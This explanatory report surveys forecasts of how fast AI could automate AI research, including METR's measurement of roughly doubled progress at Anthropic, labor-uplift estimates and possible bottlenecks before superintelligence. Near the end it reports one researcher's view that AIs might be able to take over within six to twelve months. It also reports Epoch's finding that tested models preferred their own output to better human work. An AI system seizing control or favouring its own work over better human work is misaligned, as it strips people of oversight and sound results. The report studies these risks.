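The models discussed so far begin once AI can do all AI research. Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy covers the earlier period, in which AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100%. It includes spending and hardware as well as software, so the supply of chips keeps growing during the takeoff.

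Davidson's best guess is that the end level takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting level, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from the starting level to the end level, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100, but they ignore how uneven AI's skills are. Because of that unevenness, a fairly limited system could automate a fifth of tasks long before any system could do the rest.

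As AI automates more tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest. If AI can do a fraction x of the tasks and keeps up with the humans, research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Under Amdahl's law, this is also the maximum. Davidson instead assumes that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, so the gain approaches 1/(1 − x)^3 with unlimited AI labor. Automating half of the tasks would then raise output by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by a factor of 4 to 64.

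Davidson built up the estimate in stages, which makes it possible to see how much of the result comes from feedback.

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate with rising human investment only | 8 years |
| Fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same simulation with AI helping in research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

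Help from AI shortens the takeoff by more than half, both because some simulations make AGI easy to build and because some make AI research easier to automate than other work.

Davidson then adjusted the results for what the model left out, such as abrupt advances and delays in putting AI to use. The adjusted forecast gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than one year, 50% for less than three and 80% for less than ten, provided that AGI arrived by 2100. The median time for AI to go from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating all of them was longer, at five years. This is because AI would probably automate a good part of AI research before it could automate 20% of all cognitive work.

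Davidson's best guess was that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, and algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If λ is 1, a tenfold increase in effort would shorten the first doubling to about five weeks. How long that pace could last depends on the returns to research, so this estimate has the same weakness as the feedback equation.

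*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, models the whole economy. Davidson's model fixes in advance how fast spending rises once investors see AI's potential, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner decides how much to spend on chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Building up chips and machinery too quickly costs extra, which limits how suddenly growth can take off. Like Davidson's model, GATE leaves out limits on training data.

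GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It also says that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model the period after full automation well. Their models are therefore more useful for forecasting progress toward AGI than the transition from AGI to ASI.

### Davidson and Houlden's model of full automation

Davidson and Houlden studied that later period, starting from AI that has fully automated AI research. They held the supply of chips fixed and used the feedback equation to calculate how fast and how far software would improve.

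The model starts with data on how the computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance has fallen over time. These data understate progress because AI also performs better with the same computing power, so the model uses a higher estimate. It expresses both kinds of progress as an increase in the number of AI workers. It phases in the speed-up from AI, since full automation would not happen all at once.

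Their central estimate of 1.2 for r implies a mild acceleration. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. Because their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, their simulations include explosions that die out quickly as well as very fast ones.

The size of an explosion also depends on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far AI might surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had reviewers check the result. Davidson later accepted, in a comment on the paper, that the uncertainty about this limit was much greater than the range used in the simulations. A wider range would raise the estimated probability of very large explosions.

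### Counting researchers or judging their quality

Converting all progress into a number of workers has the odd implication that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

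Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold back the rest, and without efficiency gains the company has to spread the same AI labor over more tasks as capability improves.

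Each kind of progress has its own r. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, which is barely enough for acceleration. By the earlier calculation, ten doublings would take 33 months, compared with 40 at a steady pace.

The estimate for capability was much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli calculated it from the growth of METR's time horizon, counting only the 46% of that growth that came from better software. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research work that AI couldn't yet do, assuming that research tasks vary in length in the same way as 96 of METR's test tasks. METR chose those tasks to measure AI, so they may not match the mix of work at an AI company.

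Both values of r were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it would lower the 49% figure.

The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress had one. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten.

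### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model represents the quality of researchers as "research taste". It calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments a company completes, adjusted for diminishing returns, by the company's research taste. The number of experiments depends on coding labor and experiment compute, and coding labor can only partly replace compute. Faster coding therefore helps less and less as compute becomes the limit, while better taste still raises the value of every experiment.

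The model has three stages.

| Stage | Transition | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From today to an Automated Coder (AC) | The trend in time horizon, adjusted for changes in computing power, staff and AI's help with research |
| 2 | From AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | How much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is at the start, and how fast it improves |
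| 3 | From SAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find |

The third stage has a condition much like λ > β. Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If m is greater than β, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less time than the last. With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. The April 2025 takeoff forecast implied a factor of about 0.7. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

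In 38% of the simulations, taste alone is enough to make each doubling faster than the last. In the others, ASI can still arrive within a few years because the model also includes growth in computing power. Some simulations go from SAR to ASI in months, while in others the acceleration fades and the company needs far more chips to reach ASI. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation took about five years to go from AC to ASI.

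The model's own output gave lower chances of a fast takeoff than Lifland's adjusted forecast did.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The model doesn't account for AI speeding up chip design and production. Lifland thought this could make a substantial difference within a year or so, and could bring ASI within three years even if better taste wasn't enough for sustained acceleration. Companies with abundant AI labor might also shift to research that needs fewer chips. However, Lifland expected that correcting unknown mistakes in the model would, on average, make the predicted takeoff slower, but gave this less weight. Lifland's adjustment for these factors adds 17 percentage points to the chance of a transition in under three years, so much of that forecast comes from judgment about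 things outside the model.

The time from AC to ASI is especially sensitive to how much research taste AI gains from each doubling of effective compute. It also depends on how much better the best researchers are than the median one, how good an AC's research taste is, how fast software was improving in 2024, and how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research. The developers say that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

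| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Length of tasks that AI can complete | METR's tests |
| Growth in computing power and staff | Past trends, with a slowdown projected by judgment |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI has gone from low to high human performance on other measures |
| How taste differs between median and top researchers | Estimates that include a survey with 12 responses |
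| Speed-up of research from unlimited coding labor | Judgment, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times |
| General ability of an AI with a given research skill | A very rough conversion |

The best measurements mainly help to forecast when the AC will arrive. The transition from AC to ASI depends mostly on the inputs lower in the table, and researchers have hardly begun to measure research taste directly. Kokotajlo thought that disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about any one input. Kokotajlo also wanted to look more closely at steps that take a fixed time no matter how many chips a company has. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little new evidence on takeoff speeds within a year, but by November 2026 the group had enough new data to run the model again.

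## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Most of the new data came from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks measuring how fast the company was improving its models. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Until then, forecasters outside the AI companies had relied on public benchmarks and what the companies and their staff chose to disclose. METR could compare both with internal records. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

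### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

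METR worked from records and interviews and did not try out unreleased models, though it did get their benchmark scores. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can help build its successor while the public still has only the previous generation.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

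| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgment of most of the METR team, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The measured acceleration also depends on how the index spaces its points. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

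METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models' scores don't fit that pattern, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so part of the acceleration may be a return to a more normal pace. Newer models are also near the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

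All of these figures are for well-specified tasks whose results can be graded. METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to other work.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had played a large role in late 2025.

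Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was still mainly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

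Anthropic's estimates had been rising too. In April 2026 it said that AI's effect was well short of doubling overall progress. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. In a private version of the same document, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

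A factor of 2 matters because it is part of the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists the threshold's two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than more compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

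Whether Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled depends on the comparison period. If progress was unusually slow between March 2024 and October 2025, the company could have doubled its pace since then without doubling the fastest rate it had sustained earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

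### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

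METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and of Anthropic's forecasts. The public version still contains the AECI analysis, so readers can examine the factor of 1.9, but not the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI or how much each stage of training has sped up. Figures for each stage would help show whether one is about to hold back the others.

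Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part does. It may, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

The assessment had other limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

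### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra estimates the labor uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the researchers' own work, and argues that it must be much more than two if progress has doubled. She works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the redacted evidence. If she is right, the doubling is less modest than it may sound for AI that is supposed to be close to automating research.

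Cotra begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Training compute did not start growing faster, so software has to account for the whole acceleration. If software and training compute each used to contribute half of the growth, software must contribute three times as much as before for total growth to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

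Software progress also depends on compute, which researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important, so software progress rises with the square root of labor. Under that assumption, labor must become 4 to 9 times as fast for software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast without more experiment compute.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about 10 after several months of faster progress, though it could be substantially more or less.

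Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes outside, with everything from reading to meetings going ten times as fast. This is more helpful than giving each researcher the equivalent of ten colleagues, because ten people have to coordinate and get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

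The calculation squares the software speed-up, so a small change in METR's estimate changes the result a lot. The table assumes that software previously supplied half of the growth and that labor and experiment compute are equally important. It leaves out the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Necessary speed-up of software progress | Necessary labor uplift |
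|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x or 3x, so its findings are compatible with a labor uplift of either 3x or 25x.

Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up the researchers, who then produce even better AI sooner. She writes that if this continues, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

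Forecasts depend heavily on whether the speedup compounds. If progress stays at twice the old rate, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, the next year would bring 3.4 years' worth, and the pace would go to infinity after about 17 months. Superintelligence would then arrive within 17 months, no matter how far away it was. The feedback can also fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI adds research labor.

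*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That supports Cotra's argument, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was or how close a bottleneck might be.

### Estimating the uplift from code and surveys

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had earlier used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to estimate the labor uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under the standard model in which coding used to take half of a researcher's time, this implies an uplift of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

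Kwa found that, surprisingly, the overall uplift is close to 3 whether or not extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, so AI would have to make them more than 20 times as fast at coding for their output to rise eightfold. A speed-up of four or five times would be enough if extra code can make up for other work, because researchers would then spend most of their time coding.

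The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the eightfold figure, warns that it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.8 lowers the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the uplift from 2.8 to 2.1.

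People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that useful code might have increased only about 2.5 times, which would mean an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5. Code output had risen from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so Kwa doubted that wordier code explained much of the later increase.

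Reversing Cotra's first two steps converts an uplift of 2.5 into a speedup in overall progress of about 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range. Cotra's estimate of 10 could still be right, because Kwa's data stop in June and Kwa's model leaves out any help AI gives with choosing experiments or interpreting results. But if both estimates are right, AI must have become far more useful to researchers over the summer, or already have been helping a great deal with work other than coding.

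Cotra notes that her estimate matches reports from Anthropic's employees, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of that came from inexperience with the tools, which isn't a problem at Anthropic. Still, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

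Ryan Greenblatt had doubted an even smaller figure, the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April. He defined this as the point at which a company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called an uplift of that size very unlikely and said that believing in it would mean radically shorter timelines.

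### Anthropic's scale of automation

In September 2026, Anthropic released a chart showing how the share of its AI research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude "led" more than 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

This is a graded scale like those in the first section, but it grades each task separately, so forecasters don't have to decide whether a system with uneven skills has reached a level as a whole. They can track the share of tasks at the higher levels and estimate when it will approach 100%.

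The projected date depends on the curve used. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line through these points reaches 90% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is typical of how new technologies spread, reaches it in early 2027. Benjamin Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the chart and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research might be near full automation by the end of that year.

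Neither curve accounts for differences between the tasks. AI probably took over the easiest ones first, and the last few percent could include the decisions that matter most, such as which ideas to try in the next large training run. People would still be involved in tasks that Claude leads, so a share of 100% would not by itself mean that Anthropic could do without its researchers.

Evidence from other companies is more limited. OpenAI reported that the top 10% of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows how quickly they were adopting AI, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research went.

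### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In this forecast, Lifland and colleagues considered SAR reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

They first combined METR's two main judgments, a doubling of progress and an AI share of 80%, into an estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. (Treating the acceleration as a multiplication gives the same result, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) In the AI 2027 scenario, AI doesn't provide a speed-up of that size until five months later. In August, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which predicted the fastest progress.

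Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | A straight line through the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Reported labor uplift | Exponential growth in employees' own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of research tasks | Late 2027 |
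| Software uplift per index point | The growing effect of each point of capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The extrapolations of labor uplift, research taste and automation levels all leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Most of the methods point to 2027, but they aren't independent because they draw heavily on the same year of data from the same company.

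To produce the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues kept the AI Futures Model unchanged and discarded every simulation in which AI wasn't speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste had already matched the median researcher's by September 2026, and further automation then led to a SAR by February 2027.

Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the dates later. Most simulations that reached 1.7 by November were speeding up more quickly than that, so the extra condition removed many of the fastest ones.

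Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model if the model is roughly right. Here it kept only a small, unusual subset of the simulations, which may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. If the model underestimated the current speed-up because it omits something, whatever it omits could also affect what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error in both the model's inputs and its structure but reached no strong conclusion.

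They did not adopt the February date as their own forecast. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. After weighing all the methods in November, each of them thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, provided no one deliberately slows development by much.

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the same date is implying a short transition between them. If TED-AI can only come after a SAR, then TED-AI also arrives by the end of 2027 in five out of seven of the cases where a SAR does.

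### Reactions and objections

Several well-known commentators shortened their forecasts in the following two weeks. Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. By mid-November, Patel thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, and would at least match the best experts in every field by 2030.

METR's findings were part of the reason, but Patel was also impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, where it had solved famous problems that are easy to state and check. Toby Ord had argued that there was little evidence of AI producing powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel replied that AI companies don't need this as much as mathematicians do. The companies mostly want to know which of many possible changes improve training, and they can find out by trying them, so persistence and wide knowledge might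 be enough for a lot of progress.

Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but considered a SAR in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed development. Mowshowitz also thought people were reacting too strongly to one report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months, so anyone who took them seriously should already have changed their forecast.

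In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) made the opposite complaint. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely supported METR's conclusions, but became less comfortable with them over the next few weeks.

One reason was compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers a likely driver of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but a company can also speed up research by giving researchers more chips to test ideas. This would weaken Cotra's argument. If experiment compute had doubled relative to its earlier trend, the labor uplift needed at her second step would fall from 4–9 to 2–4.5. A shortage of chips could then end the acceleration even if AI kept getting better at research.

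*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, raised a different doubt a month before METR's report. Lambert agreed that AI would become superhuman at the engineering needed to train models on large numbers of chips. That would make experiments much easier, but he did not expect it to change the nature of the models. On this view, an acceleration like the one METR measured could be real and still not lead to a SAR, because a shortage of good ideas would limit progress once engineering was easy.

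Even so, by late November some skeptics gave fast scenarios a substantial probability. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so under his forecast the transition could be very fast but will more likely take over a decade.

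Tadepalli's other objection concerns the forecast of TED-AI. METR measured how far AI had sped up AI research, which is evidence about how soon a SAR might arrive, but it did not study how long a SAR would need to match top experts in every other field. The AI Futures Model treats that transition as more AI research, which a SAR would do very quickly. People with longer timelines often expect the transition to depend on things outside an AI company, such as collecting data on other kinds of work. Tadepalli had not decided who was right, but METR's findings give people who expect a long delay between SAR and TED-AI no reason to expect a shorter one.

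## What could make the later transitions slow

Some forecasters expect a long wait between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and AI that matches top experts in every field (TED-AI), or between AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually because of a particular obstacle. AI may lack an ability that nobody yet knows how to give it, or developers may run short of chips, power or money. Some experiments take a long time no matter who designs them, institutions change slowly, and governments may decide to hold AI back. These obstacles would lengthen different transitions, and some would delay AI's effects on the economy more than its development.

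### Routes around an obstacle

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI.

| Route | How it could lead to ASI | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | Money, chips, energy and data may not grow fast enough |
| New paradigms | Researchers find a different architecture or training method | Nobody can predict when |
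| Groups of agents | Many AGIs divide up problems, as a company or a market does | Large groups may be hard to coordinate, and may help with only some problems |
| Recursive improvement | AI does the research that produces better AI | Research may get harder, or its results harder to check |

Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one helps with the others. If one route stops working, the transition should take about as long as the fastest remaining route. A strong case for a slow transition therefore needs an obstacle that all the routes share, or a separate obstacle on each.

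Even if no single AI system gets past human level, many copies working together might outperform any human organization if they were organized well. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a company could in principle run about 1,000 times as many copies after three years. But nobody knows how many kinds of problems large groups of AIs could solve by working together.

For this reason, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stall at or near human level, at least if we count what groups of AIs can do together. They think it more likely, with low confidence, that progress either levels off before AGI or continues fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI. On that view, a long delay would come either before AGI, for instance between an Automated Coder (AC) and TED-AI, or well beyond human level.

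### Missing abilities

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. A SAR also has to judge which research is worth doing, and TED-AI has to match lawyers, managers and designers, whose work is hard to grade. If training works well only where grading is easy, developers could reach an AC soon and then wait years for the next two levels.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

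Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measures the shortfall. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many human projects would also fall short of it. More chips might not have helped, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another test of AI agents on whole research projects, concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

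Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work. In an early attempt, AI failed all the tasks of one researcher, Anson Ho, who predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In a larger round in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

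In November, Hong published results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but GPT-6.2 Astra got 65%, no more than its predecessor, even though the two new models scored about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. No model met the employee standard, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. The results suggest that judgment doesn't automatically improve with benchmark scores, but that a developer can improve it quickly.

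The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives more support to those who expect fast progress. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) still put the failure rate above 95%. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for that model.

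If the score follows an S-shaped curve through 2.5% and 41.3%, it will reach 90% in about ten more months and 99% in about nineteen. But two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the last projects may need skills that improve more slowly. A freelancer's client has also already decided what is worth making, and a SAR would have to make that kind of decision well. The index is therefore better evidence about automating ordinary remote work than about the step from AC to SAR.

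Some of the abilities AI still lacks involve learning. People keep learning on the job, often from few examples, while today's models stop changing when training ends and then rely on notes and retrieved text. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods won't reach AGI without additions such as continual learning. They also note that developers have added to these methods many times, and that known weaknesses, such as made-up facts, have eased somewhat with each generation of models. Continual learning may delay TED-AI only slightly if it can be added in the same way, but the delay could be long if it requires giving up training on large fixed datasets, and present trends would not show that delay in advance.

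Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, proposed the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis that would affect the highest levels. It holds that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton.

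AI has since proved major mathematical results that go well beyond existing human ones, including that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. But humans had already posed that question and supplied most of the concepts, so the proof doesn't refute the hypothesis. If the barrier is real, it would mainly lengthen the path from TED-AI to ASI, since matching experts mostly requires concepts that experts already have.

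### Chips, energy, money and data

Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, but it can't grow that fast forever. Each new generation of data centers needs more power, land and chips, and investors will pay for them only if AI earns enough. Even with enough chips, the time it takes to move data between them can limit what a larger system achieves.

How much a shortage would matter depends on the distance between the levels. The table starts from Davidson's best guess and highest plausible figure for the distance between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. It converts both into years, leaving out any speed-up from AI's help with research.

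| Growth of effective compute | Factor of 10,000 | Factor of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, close to past trends | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 4.5-fold: spending stops growing | 6.1 years | 12.2 years |
| 2.6-fold: spending stops growing and algorithms double in efficiency half as often | 9.6 years | 19.3 years |

A limit on spending alone lengthens the transition by about half. The forecast approaches two decades only if algorithmic progress also slows and the distance between levels is very large. A spending limit could plausibly slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for experiments. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues that faster coding only shifts the bottleneck to hardware and to checking results.

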